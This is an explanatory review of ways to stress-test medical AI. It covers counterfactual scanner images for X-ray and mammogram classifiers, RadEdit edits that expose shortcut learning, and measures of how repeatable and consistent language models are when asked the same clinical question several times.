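Few hospitals can scan the same patients on every machine with which they might use an AI model, and a hospital replacing a scanner rarely runs the old and new ones side by side for long. A hospital can instead take an image from its existing scanner and use a generative model (an AI model that produces images) to estimate how the same patient would have looked on the other scanner.

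In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this idea on chest X-rays and mammograms. They call the generated image a *counterfactual* because it shows how the original might have looked if it had come from a different scanner. They also had real images from the other scanners, so they could check whether the simulated change in a model's performance matched the real one.

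### Swapping the scanner label

The generator has two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a set of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The decoder also receives labels, in this case the scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's sex. Since the label already supplies the scanner, training encourages the latent variables to hold everything else, such as the shape of the ribs and heart. Making a counterfactual takes three steps:

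1. Encode the real image with its true labels to infer its latent variables. Keep the residual as well, which is the fine detail that the decoder fails to rebuild.
2. Replace the scanner label and leave everything else alone.
3. Decode the same latent variables with the new label, and add the residual back.

Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, give the arithmetic for the same type of generator. In their version the size of the residual does not depend on the label, so the formula reduces to:

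counterfactual = original + (decoded with new label − decoded with old label)

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 140 in the original image, and the decoder gives 136 with the old label and 150 with the new one. The counterfactual pixel is 140 + (150 − 136) = 154. Where the two decoded versions match, the pixel keeps its original brightness, which is why most of the anatomy is unchanged.

The generator can make changes that adjusting brightness, contrast or blur cannot, such as adding or removing printed text. In the chest X-ray collection that Stammel and colleagues used, some images from one make of scanner have text printed on them, while the Philips images do not. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024), an earlier paper on this kind of generator, shows it removing the text when it converts an image to the Philips style and adding text when it converts in the other direction.

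The method also assumes a causal graph, a diagram of which factors affect the image and one another. Suppose one scanner is in an emergency department and scans sicker patients, but the graph leaves this out. The generator may then treat signs of severe illness as part of that scanner's style, so changing the scanner label would also make the patient look more or less sick.

### Simulated and real changes compared

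The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images. Stammel and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on images from one make of scanner (Philips or IDC) and tested them on images from the other. The mammograms came from the EMBED collection. They trained models to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. They used three network architectures (a ResNet, a DenseNet and a vision transformer) and trained each with three random seeds.

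For every model they measured the change in performance from its ordinary test images to:

- real images from the other scanner, from patients matched by age and by how common each diagnosis or density grade was
- counterfactual versions of the ordinary test images
- the ordinary test images after one of five simple perturbations, which altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur or gamma (the brightness of the mid-tones).

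Stammel and colleagues measured performance with average precision for pneumonia and AUROC for breast density. Average precision measures how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The table shows how strongly the simulated changes correlated with the real ones. They ran the same test for a change of patient sex, and for a change of both sex and scanner.

| Change | Counterfactual images | Best simple perturbation |
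|---|---|---|
| X-ray, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| X-ray, sex | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| X-ray, scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammogram, scanner | 0.69 | weak, not significant |

The counterfactuals also correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every change of scanner. In the Philips comparison, real performance fell substantially, and the simple perturbations consistently underestimated the fall. In the IDC comparison, real performance rose, which the simple perturbations failed to predict. Changes of sex had smaller effects on performance that were harder to predict, and no method consistently matched the real results on female patients.

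Correlation ignores the size of the errors, so this table gives the average gap between the predicted and the real change:

| Comparison | Counterfactual images | Best simple perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, Philips | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| X-ray, IDC | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Mammogram, Senographe 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Mammogram, Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Mammogram, Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

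The counterfactuals were much closer than the best simple perturbation in two of the five rows and about as close in the other three. But the best perturbation differed from row to row (blur for IDC, sharpness for Philips), so a hospital without real images from the new scanner could not know which to pick.

The Senographe 2000D result is worrying because the counterfactuals probably predicted only about a quarter of the real drop in AUROC. The simple perturbations hardly changed the AUROC and were wrong by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real drop was probably about 0.04. The counterfactuals were wrong by 0.031, which suggests they predicted a drop of only about 0.01. One possible reason is a shortage of training images. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* reports that over 90% of the EMBED images it used came from a single scanner, which left the generator few images from the others. That generator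 also worked at 224 × 192 pixels, far below the resolution of a real mammogram, so it could not have reproduced differences in fine texture.

Simple perturbations probably understate the effects of real shifts partly because developers train on similar alterations. The training data for Stammel and colleagues' models included blurred and recoloured images, though the test versions were altered more strongly. Average precision and AUROC can also miss flipped decisions like those Young and colleagues found. A counterfactual test produces a pair of images for each patient, so researchers could calculate a flip rate directly, but Stammel and colleagues report only changes in overall performance.

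### What the correlation of 0.93 rests on

The 0.93 comes from 18 points (three architectures, three seeds and two directions of scanner change), which are far from independent. All nine models trained on one scanner were tested on the same generated images and the same real patients. If the generator got one direction right by luck, all nine points for that direction would line up. The published p-value, below one in a million, does not account for this dependence.

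Nine of the points belong to a direction in which performance fell and nine to one in which it rose. A simulation that predicted only those two averages correctly would still have a high correlation. A hospital has the narrower question of which of several models, all trained on images from the old scanner, will perform best on the new one.

The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which helps to answer that. Tau is the number of pairs of points that the simulation and the real test put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Eighteen points make 153 pairs, and in 81 of them the two models come from different directions of scanner change. A simulation that ordered those 81 correctly and the other 72 at random would score 81/153 = 0.53 on average. The published tau for scanner changes on chest X-rays is 0.49, so it provides no evidence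 that the simulation can rank models facing the same change of scanner, although the abstract lists model ranking among the things the method captures. For a change of sex, tau was 0.70, which suggests some ability to rank models facing the same change.

The simple perturbations were also at a disadvantage because the generator learned from images taken on the target scanner, whereas raising the brightness by half is not specific to any scanner and is the same change whichever scanner is the target. A fairer comparison would adjust the brightness, contrast and sharpness to match a sample of the new scanner's images. Stammel and colleagues reply that their perturbations are representative examples of common robustness tests, not an exhaustive set of ways to predict performance. That is reasonable, but it means the gap between 0.93 and 0.30 shows the weakness of off-the-shelf perturbations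 more than the need for a generator.

The real images used as the reference also came from different patients, and matching by age and diagnosis leaves differences in, for example, how severe the pneumonia was. These differences could make a good simulation look wrong, or a flawed one look right if the generator had learned them as part of the scanner's style. Simulated scanner changes call for the same caution that Stammel and colleagues apply to sex. They acknowledge that swapping the sex label may also change anatomical, scanning or shortcut cues that go with it, so they don't interpret the result as a pure effect of biological sex.

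### When the generator is at fault

A generator can only imitate a scanner that is represented in its training data, so a hospital cannot use this method for a new scanner model that has not yet produced any images. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim a useful signal only for "specific, represented distribution shifts". They think the method is most useful where labelled images from the new scanner are scarce. The generator needs images labelled by scanner but not by diagnosis, and each counterfactual keeps the diagnosis of the original image. A hospital with thousands of images from the new scanner could therefore start testing before anyone had labelled them with diagnoses.

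The generated image can safely keep the original's diagnosis label only if the generator preserves the signs of disease. If it smooths away a faint patch of pneumonia, a model that correctly reports clear lungs will be marked wrong. Roschewitz and colleagues describe two known faults in this family of generators. Sometimes the generator fails to apply the requested change, so the image hardly differs from the original and the diagnostic model looks robust. A common remedy is to train the generator further against a classifier that checks for the requested change, but this can exaggerate features that were meant to stay the same.

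Researchers have several checks for such faults. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses these:

- Regenerate the image with its label unchanged, and measure how far the result is from the original.
- Change the label, change it back, and measure the same distance.
- Measure how much of the patient's identity survives the change.

The first check is a weak test of the type of generator described above. When the old and new labels are the same, the bracketed term in the formula is zero, so the generator returns the original image however poor its decoder is.

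Another common check uses a separate classifier to test whether the counterfactual looks like an image from the intended scanner. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025) showed in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* that this check can mislead. They used simulated brain scans to which software had added a known deformation, so they could compare each generated counterfactual with the correct one. Of the two generators they tested, the one that did better on the classifier check produced counterfactuals that were further from the correct ones. Reviewers objected that correct counterfactuals are rarely available for real patients. Stanley and colleagues replied that "travelling subjects", people scanned on several machines, could provide them.

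Stammel and colleagues rely mainly on the agreement with real performance. They also cite a benchmark in which their type of generator outperformed other types on this kind of test. They note that experts can inspect the images, but leave evaluation by radiologists to future work.

### RadEdit: changing one part of an X-ray

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) edit one region of an image according to a text instruction and keep the rest as it was, instead of converting the whole image to another scanner's style. Their generator is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. They trained it on 487,680 chest X-rays with text from radiologists' reports or lists of abnormalities.

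The user draws an "edit" mask where the instruction applies and a "keep" mask over what must not change. At each step, the program restores the original image inside the keep mask. Anything outside both masks can change slightly so that no visible border appears around the edit.

The second mask matters because the generator learns the same false associations as a diagnostic model. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so the two usually appear together in the training images. When the researchers tried to remove the collapsed lung with an earlier method that used only a text instruction, the drain disappeared too. That spoiled the test, which was meant to show whether a model was detecting the drain instead of the disease.

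With the keep mask over the drain, RadEdit produced 628 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with only 16 in the real test set. A model that was 93.3% accurate on ordinary test images was 17.9% accurate on the edited ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on X-rays where all those with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it from another. The classifier was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images. The researchers then edited out the signs of COVID-19 but left features such as the hospital's markers, and its accuracy was 5.5% because it had learned to recognise where the image came from.

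To check that poor editing had not caused these failures, Pérez-García and colleagues ran the same images through a second model, trained on data less likely to teach the shortcut:

| Task | Model | Ordinary images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | less biased | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung | biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung | less biased | 93.7% | 81.7% |

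The less biased COVID-19 model did no worse on the edited images, so the edits had probably worked. The collapsed-lung result is less clear. Pérez-García and colleagues attribute the remaining 12-point drop to a milder form of the same bias, but traces of collapsed lung in some edited images would have the same effect. The percentages in each row aren't strictly comparable, because the edited sets contain only patients without the disease.

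A third experiment shows how large an editing error can be. The researchers edited X-rays of healthy lungs to add fluid, then asked a model to outline the lungs and scored the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 100. The model scored 95.5 on the original X-rays, 93.9 after RadEdit's edits, and 78.9 after edits by the earlier method, which was given the same instruction but moved the edges of the lungs. A tester who used only the earlier method would have reported a serious weakness in the model, although almost all of the drop came from the editing.

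RadEdit is better suited to testing a specific suspicion than to predicting how a model will perform on a new scanner. The user must first guess which shortcut the model may be using, and needs masks of the disease and of whatever must stay unchanged. Pérez-García and colleagues also warn that a drop in performance on edited images does not necessarily indicate real-world performance. Unlike Stammel and colleagues, they did not compare the size of their drops with results on real images of the same kind.

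### Other checks against real data

The most encouraging of these studies is *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (Killeen, Wan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated whole-body CT scans of imaginary patients with a chosen sex, age, height and weight, and used them to test models that estimate body fat and muscle. The body-fat model's average error was 1.20 percentage points on real patients like those in the training data, and 3.66 on a different group. A standard statistical method, which reweights the familiar patients to resemble the new group, predicted an error of only 1.31 points. Testing on the generated patients did reveal the problem, with errors above 3 points.

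The researchers also compressed and rebuilt the real scans to check whether the generator's image compression was distorting the result, and the model's errors hardly changed. The test was still easy, because they had created the difference between the groups themselves by altering the link between body size and body fat. To match the real errors closely, they also had to discard generated patients who did not fit the new group's version of that link. A hospital would not normally know the new group's link in advance.

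In MRI, simulations have made models look better than they are. Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, studied software that removes the blur caused by a patient's movement. They asked volunteers to move their heads during scans, then simulated movement of similar severity on other scans, using geometry rather than a generative model. In a blind comparison of 64 pairs of corrected images, the real scan had clearly more blur left in 75% of pairs, and the two were similar in the rest. However, one person judged all the pairs, which came from only eight real and eight simulated scans. *NIMARC-MRI* (2026) reports a correction model that did well on simulated movement but did not significantly improve real clinical scans, though those were already of good quality. As with the Senographe 2000D, a small drop in performance on a simulated test would have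 been falsely reassuring.

Simple perturbations have some support from outside medicine. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared models that label street scenes. Average performance over 15 perturbations correlated at 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and darkness. The correlations for individual perturbations varied widely, from 0.87 for artificial snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for brightness as a substitute for night. High correlations are easier to achieve here because the study used overall performance instead of the drop in performance, and a good model tends to do well in any weather. Still, the results suggest that an average over many perturbations may be more informative than the single ones that Stammel and colleagues tested.

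Generated images can also fill gaps in a test set. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated chest CT images for ten groups of patients by age and sex, and tested a COVID-19 classifier on them. For the seven groups they could evaluate, the order from best to worst performance was the same on the generated images as on a large set of real scans. The order on a small set of real scans had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with the order on the large set.

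That perfect ranking probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers drew the large real set from a pool in which about 72% of the images had been used to train the generator, so the training images and the real set were not independent. The generator also controlled age poorly. A separate classifier recognised the intended age group in only about a third of the generated images, compared with a fifth expected by chance.

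For groups with fewer than 1,500 real images in the small test set, the generated images estimated performance more accurately than the real ones, with an average error of 0.081 compared with 0.183 on a scale where 1 is a perfect classifier. For larger groups, the real images were more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 compared with 0.178. Each patient contributed about 90 images, so 1,500 images come from only about 17 people. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this threshold will differ for other generators, but a hospital that can collect a few dozen labelled scans from its new machine may learn more from those than from thousands of generated images.

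## Asking a language model the same clinical question many times

Unlike most image classifiers, a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a tester can measure its repeatability just by repeating the question.

For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three public chatbots (ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1) in July 2026. They asked every question again about ten days later in a new conversation. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written the answers compared each pair and called it consistent if both answers would lead a patient to do the same thing.

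| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent pairs | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |
| Pairs different enough to change what a patient does | 5.3% | 8.7% | 12.0% |
| Contradictory pairs | 0.7% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Acceptable answers, first round | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable answers, second round | 86.7% | 80.0% | 72.0% |

The share of acceptable answers hardly changed between rounds, but the verdicts on some questions did change. The published kappas for acceptability (0.78, 0.68 and 0.59) imply that the verdict changed on roughly 7, 15 and 24 of the 150 questions. They also imply that about 15 of ChatGPT-5.5's 18 unacceptable first answers were unacceptable again in the second round, as were about 28 of Grok's 39. Most patients who got bad advice would therefore have got bad advice again by asking a second time.

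Some of these changes probably came from the reviewers, since two physicians judging the same answer did not always agree (kappa 0.86). The companies may also have changed their models between rounds. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, which showed a model's name but not its exact version.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested newer models through the interfaces that software developers use. The models checked medical-device documents against requirements, such as whether a study of a blood glucose meter had included at least two meters. Suzuki sent each of 70 prompts five times a day, on two days, to seven models through two services each. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed their verdict on at least one prompt. Within a day, Claude Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service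 changed its verdict on 11 prompts and the passages it cited as evidence on 23. On the question about the two meters, one run answered "Satisfied", another "Not satisfied", and the other three "Cannot determine". The study did not measure which answers were right. It also presents a repeatable system that Suzuki built, so an independent replication would be welcome.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

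A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(*z* / T) / Σ exp(*z* / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are two drug names, with scores of 2 and 1. The first drug has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 99.3% at 0.2. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws the second drug, the model writes the rest of the answer to fit that drug, so one unlikely draw can change the whole recommendation.

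Models on shared servers give varying answers even at temperature zero, a setting that should make every answer identical because the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to changes in server load, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. On a machine that keeps only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied.

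Rounding also matters at higher temperatures because it slightly changes the token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this had a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Small disturbances likewise have the most effect on a model's reading of cervix photographs when the case is borderline.

Suzuki tested the batching explanation by running an open model, Gemma 4, on a private server that received eight requests at a time. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 350 outputs were identical to those from requests sent one by one. With that software off and nothing else changed, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the verdict varied on five. The fix made the run take 18% longer. It did not protect against a change of hardware. Switching to a different type of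 graphics chip changed the verdict on 30 of 650 identical prompts.

Users of commercial models often can't use such a fix, or even set the temperature to zero. Eight of the 14 combinations of model and service that Suzuki tested rejected the setting, and Google's four accept it, but it has no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did run at temperature zero, changed its verdict within a day on four prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's, although a difference that small could be chance. The full text varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic and two through Amazon, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. A hospital therefore needs to record which service it tested as well as which model.

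Companies can also update a model without telling its users. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent updates among the causes of variation and limits their effect by running the methods it compares on the same day. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the variation a hospital would see over a year. In Suzuki's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts did not vary across the five runs on each day, but one or two differed between days, although the model name had not changed. The cause is unknown, and testing on only one day would have missed the difference.

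Five identical answers to a question are weak evidence of stability, because they rule out only a very unstable model on that question. A model that departs from its usual answer in 45% of runs still has about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of giving its usual answer five times in a row.

### 912,000 answers to 608 cases

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) used far more repeats on older models in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*. They tested ChatGPT-4, the smaller ChatGPT-4o-mini, and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small open model. They used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options, and the cases of 90 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose illness earlier doctors could not identify. The patients' records were not public, so they are unlikely to have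 been in the models' training data.

The researchers gave each model every case with five prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diseases, explaining the disease mechanism, or updating probabilities with new evidence. They ran every combination 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 608 × 5 × 3 × 100 = 912,000 answers. Repeatability was the agreement between the 100 runs of one prompt, and reproducibility was the agreement between prompts. They measured each in two ways.

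**Semantic score.** A separate program, called an embedding model, converts each answer into a long list of numbers that represents a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The score rescales the average cosine to run from 0 to 1:

semantic repeatability = (average cosine over all pairs of runs + 1) / 2

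**Internal score.** This uses the probabilities the model assigned to the 30 likeliest tokens at each step. Their entropy measures how undecided the model was:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, 1 when two are equally likely, and log₂ 30 = 4.9 when all 30 are. The score averages it over every position and every run:

internal repeatability = 1 − average entropy / log₂ 30

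Both scores varied with the prompt. For ChatGPT-4, the prompt about updating probabilities gave the most similar answers. Scores varied less between prompts on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. The paper's abstract describes this as less variable responses, but scores can be similar across prompts and still be low.

Repeatability and reproducibility generally did not track diagnostic accuracy. Shyr and colleagues could check this only for ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions, where doctors in an earlier study had marked the model's answers. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between cases the model had got right and cases it had got wrong. For the prompt about matching symptoms and test results to diseases, the internal score was higher when the diagnosis was correct (p < 0.001). Reproducibility was not significantly linked to accuracy.

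This result is slightly odd, because the repeatability of a diagnosis should have some connection with its accuracy. If a case has one correct diagnosis and two runs name different ones, at least one run must be wrong. One explanation is that the doctors had marked answers from the earlier study, not the 100 new runs. Another is that the scores do not measure whether the diagnosis stayed the same.

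### How a model can change the drug and keep its score

Suppose two long answers are identical except that one recommends warfarin and the other aspirin. If the shared text accounts for 95% of each embedding's squared length, and the parts that represent the drug names are perpendicular, the cosine is 0.95 and the semantic score is 0.975. Real embedding models may separate some drugs better than this, but each embedding summarises a whole passage, of which one word is a small part.

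The internal score has the same weakness. Take an answer of 200 tokens in which 199 are certain and one is an even choice between two drugs. The average entropy is 1/200 = 0.005, so the score is 0.999, although half the runs recommend one drug and half the other. The score is useful as a measure of how undecided the model was within each run, but it doesn't measure agreement between answers.

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses embeddings this way. Its models repeated their exact wording only 11–26% of the time, but the similarity in meaning was 0.94–0.97, and the paper concludes that the main risk is variable phrasing and emphasis rather than contradictory content. That may be true, but changing a few drugs or doses would barely lower a similarity of 0.95. A tester can avoid this problem by extracting the diagnosis, drug, dose and urgency from each answer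 and comparing those. Xiao and colleagues had doctors do something close to this, which is slower but measures differences that would matter to a patient.

The reproducibility scores are even harder to interpret. Shyr and colleagues average the 100 embeddings for each prompt before comparing prompts, which removes most of the variation between runs. If every prompt produced warfarin in half its runs and aspirin in the other half, the averages would match and semantic reproducibility would be close to a perfect 1. Internal reproducibility compares only the average entropies, so a model that diagnosed meningitis with one prompt and migraine with another would score 1 if its average entropy was equally low for both.

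The smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. Shyr and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity may stop it from adapting too closely to each prompt. It might also have written similar generic text whatever the prompt asked for. The study did not measure its accuracy. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 was the most consistent model across reworded medical questions but the least accurate, at 33.0–43.5%.

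### Whether a new prompt tests reproducibility or robustness

Shyr and colleagues classify changing the prompt as a test of reproducibility, using definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. This classification fits because they chose the prompts in advance and compared the outputs with one another. It would have been a test of robustness if they had measured how accuracy changed from prompt to prompt. Researchers can use the same answers for both tests if they grade them for accuracy.

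However, the five prompts asked for different things. A list of possible diseases should differ from an explanation of a disease mechanism, so some of the difference in meaning comes from the prompts themselves. Only the final diagnosis should stay the same, which is another reason to compare diagnoses instead of whole answers.

How much the result matters depends on who writes the prompt. If a vendor builds one fixed prompt into its product, patients never encounter the other four, and testing a different prompt is in effect testing a different product. If doctors type their own instructions, prompts vary in normal use.

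A comparison of prompts also needs to report the repeat error. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) uses a suitable design, although it compares ways of accessing a model rather than prompts. With three runs in each of two conditions, a tester can compare nine pairs of runs across conditions and three pairs within each condition. If the pairs across conditions agree as well as the pairs within them, changing the condition has added nothing to the ordinary variation between runs.

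### When three runs agree and kappa is zero

Kappa can be near zero even when repeats usually agree, as with the cervical model that classified almost every woman as normal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, used two older models to turn free-text ultrasound reports on 215 women with adnexal masses (growths on or near the ovaries) into structured reports. Each model processed every report three times, and radiologists graded the quality of the outputs. All three versions got the same grade for 81.4% of reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 84.2% with GPT-4, but kappa was 0.138 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.005 for GPT-4.

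The formula shows why:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4's runs disagreed on 34 reports. If one run was graded below "structured" on 33 of these reports and two runs were on the other, then 35 of the 645 outputs were below that grade, and two runs of the same report agreed 89.46% of the time. Because almost every output had the same grade, two outputs from unrelated reports would agree 89.74% of the time. That gives a kappa of (0.8946 − 0.8974) / (1 − 0.8974) = −0.03, close to the published figure.

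Zhang and colleagues argue that raw agreement is more meaningful here and call the reproducibility excellent. Kappa would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of the whole system's reliability, but it does reflect the fact that a poor output in one run hardly predicted a poor output in another run of the same report. A majority vote easily removes errors scattered like this, and the published success rate of 99.5% for GPT-4 comes from a vote over the three runs. At least 34 of the 645 single outputs (5.3%) fell short, so a hospital that ran the model once per report should expect about ten times as many failures as the published rate suggests.

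The paper also reports that at least two of the three runs agreed for over 90% of reports. This test is very easy to pass, because if the outputs fall into only two classes, at least two of any three must match.

Other coefficients can differ just as sharply. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored clinical summaries five times. The ICC was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt, while kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Readers can usually work out why if they have the raw agreement and the number of outputs in each class.

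### Two models that are right 90% of the time

Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right on every case, independently in each run. Another is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest. Their average accuracy is the same, but the share of cases on which every run is right is very different:

| Runs per case | Random errors | Fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
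| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |

The figures for random errors are powers of 0.9, such as 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for ten runs. A real model's chance of being right varies from case to case, so its all-runs-correct score is the average of *pᵢᵏ*, where *pᵢ* is the chance of being right on case *i* and *k* is the number of runs. With an average accuracy of 90% and ten runs, the score must lie between 35% and 90%.

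The model with the lower score is not necessarily worse. A majority vote over five runs would make the model with random errors right 99.1% of the time, but would not help the model with fixed errors. However, doctors might learn which cases that model gets wrong and stop using it for them.

A model's exam total can stay nearly the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, an older study, GPT-3.5 scored between 201 and 208 out of 335 on five attempts, but 21–33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next. Newer models can have equally steady totals. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical tasks, and the standard deviation of its overall score was at most 0.4 points. This suggests that the average is stable, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

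Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both kinds of error in 18 recent models. Their 544 questions are simple and not medical, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture, and they chose questions that earlier models had sometimes failed. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that four runs would all be right. If *c* of *n* runs are correct, the estimate is the share of possible sets of *k* runs that contain no error:

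all-runs-correct = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With five of six runs correct, five of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so the estimate is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that method overestimates on average.

| Model | One run right | All four right | All four right if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
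| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% |

The last column is the single-run accuracy to the fourth power. All four models scored well above that, so many of their errors recurred on the same questions. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires four correct runs on each of four closely related questions. On average, about half of the shortfall on that score came from questions a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

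### Scoring the worst of several answers

Clinical answers are often partly right, and worst-of-*k* extends the all-runs-correct score to such answers. The tester generates *k* answers to each question, scores them, takes the lowest score, and averages these lowest scores over all the questions. If four answers to a question score 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.30, their average is 0.64 but the worst-of-four score is 0.30. When answers can only be right (1) or wrong (0), worst-of-*k* equals the all-runs-correct score, because the lowest score is 1 only if every answer is right.

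OpenAI used this approach in HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance dropped by a third. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) calculated the lowest score among repeated answers to the same dental question, using one to ten answers. Scores fell least on multiple-choice questions and most in conversations with several turns, where missing information early can lead a model to make mistakes later.

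A worst-of-*k* score can only stay level or fall as *k* rises, so a drop of a third means little without the value of *k*. The measure also magnifies marking errors. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good answers, a model that answers perfectly will appear to fail at least once in ten runs on 18% of questions. A patient usually sees only one answer, so the worst of ten is closer to what a hospital should expect when ten patients ask the same question than to what one patient should expect.

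*CARM* (2026) applies the measure to mathematics and warns against treating it as evidence of robustness to distribution shift. A model could answer a neatly written question well all ten times and still answer it badly every time if the question contained spelling mistakes.

Even an all-runs-correct score can miss changes that matter to a patient, because it treats all failures alike. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents (language models that can take actions) that ordered tests and medicines in a simulated hospital record system. They ran 50 tasks five times each on two small open models. At a temperature of 0.7, the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 28 tasks the difference involved a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured, and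 on 26 the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark marked every run as the same failure. Both models are much weaker than current commercial ones, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial models, but a pass-or-fail score would hide the same changes in any model.

The share of tasks with at least one differing result also rises with the number of runs. If each run has a 5% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is 23% in five runs and 40% in ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report how often two runs of the same task differ, which was 78% of the time for Llama's orders. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5's verdict changed at least once in five runs on 16% of prompts, but any two runs of the same prompt differed only 8% of the time.

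## Changing the wording, order or content of clinical questions

Repeating a question word for word misses much of the variation in real use. Patients make typing errors, play down their symptoms and forget to attach photographs. A stress test can imitate any of these by altering the question, but the tester has to decide beforehand how the answer should change, if at all.

In a same-answer test, the tester makes changes that leave the correct answer the same, such as adding typing errors, changing the tone, reordering the options or mentioning something irrelevant. In a changed-answer test, the tester alters a decisive finding so that a different answer becomes correct, or removes something essential, such as a scan, so that the model should decline to answer. One case in *MedEinst* (2026) keeps a long list of symptoms identical but changes a single item in the patient's history, from a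 collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein, which changes the correct diagnosis.

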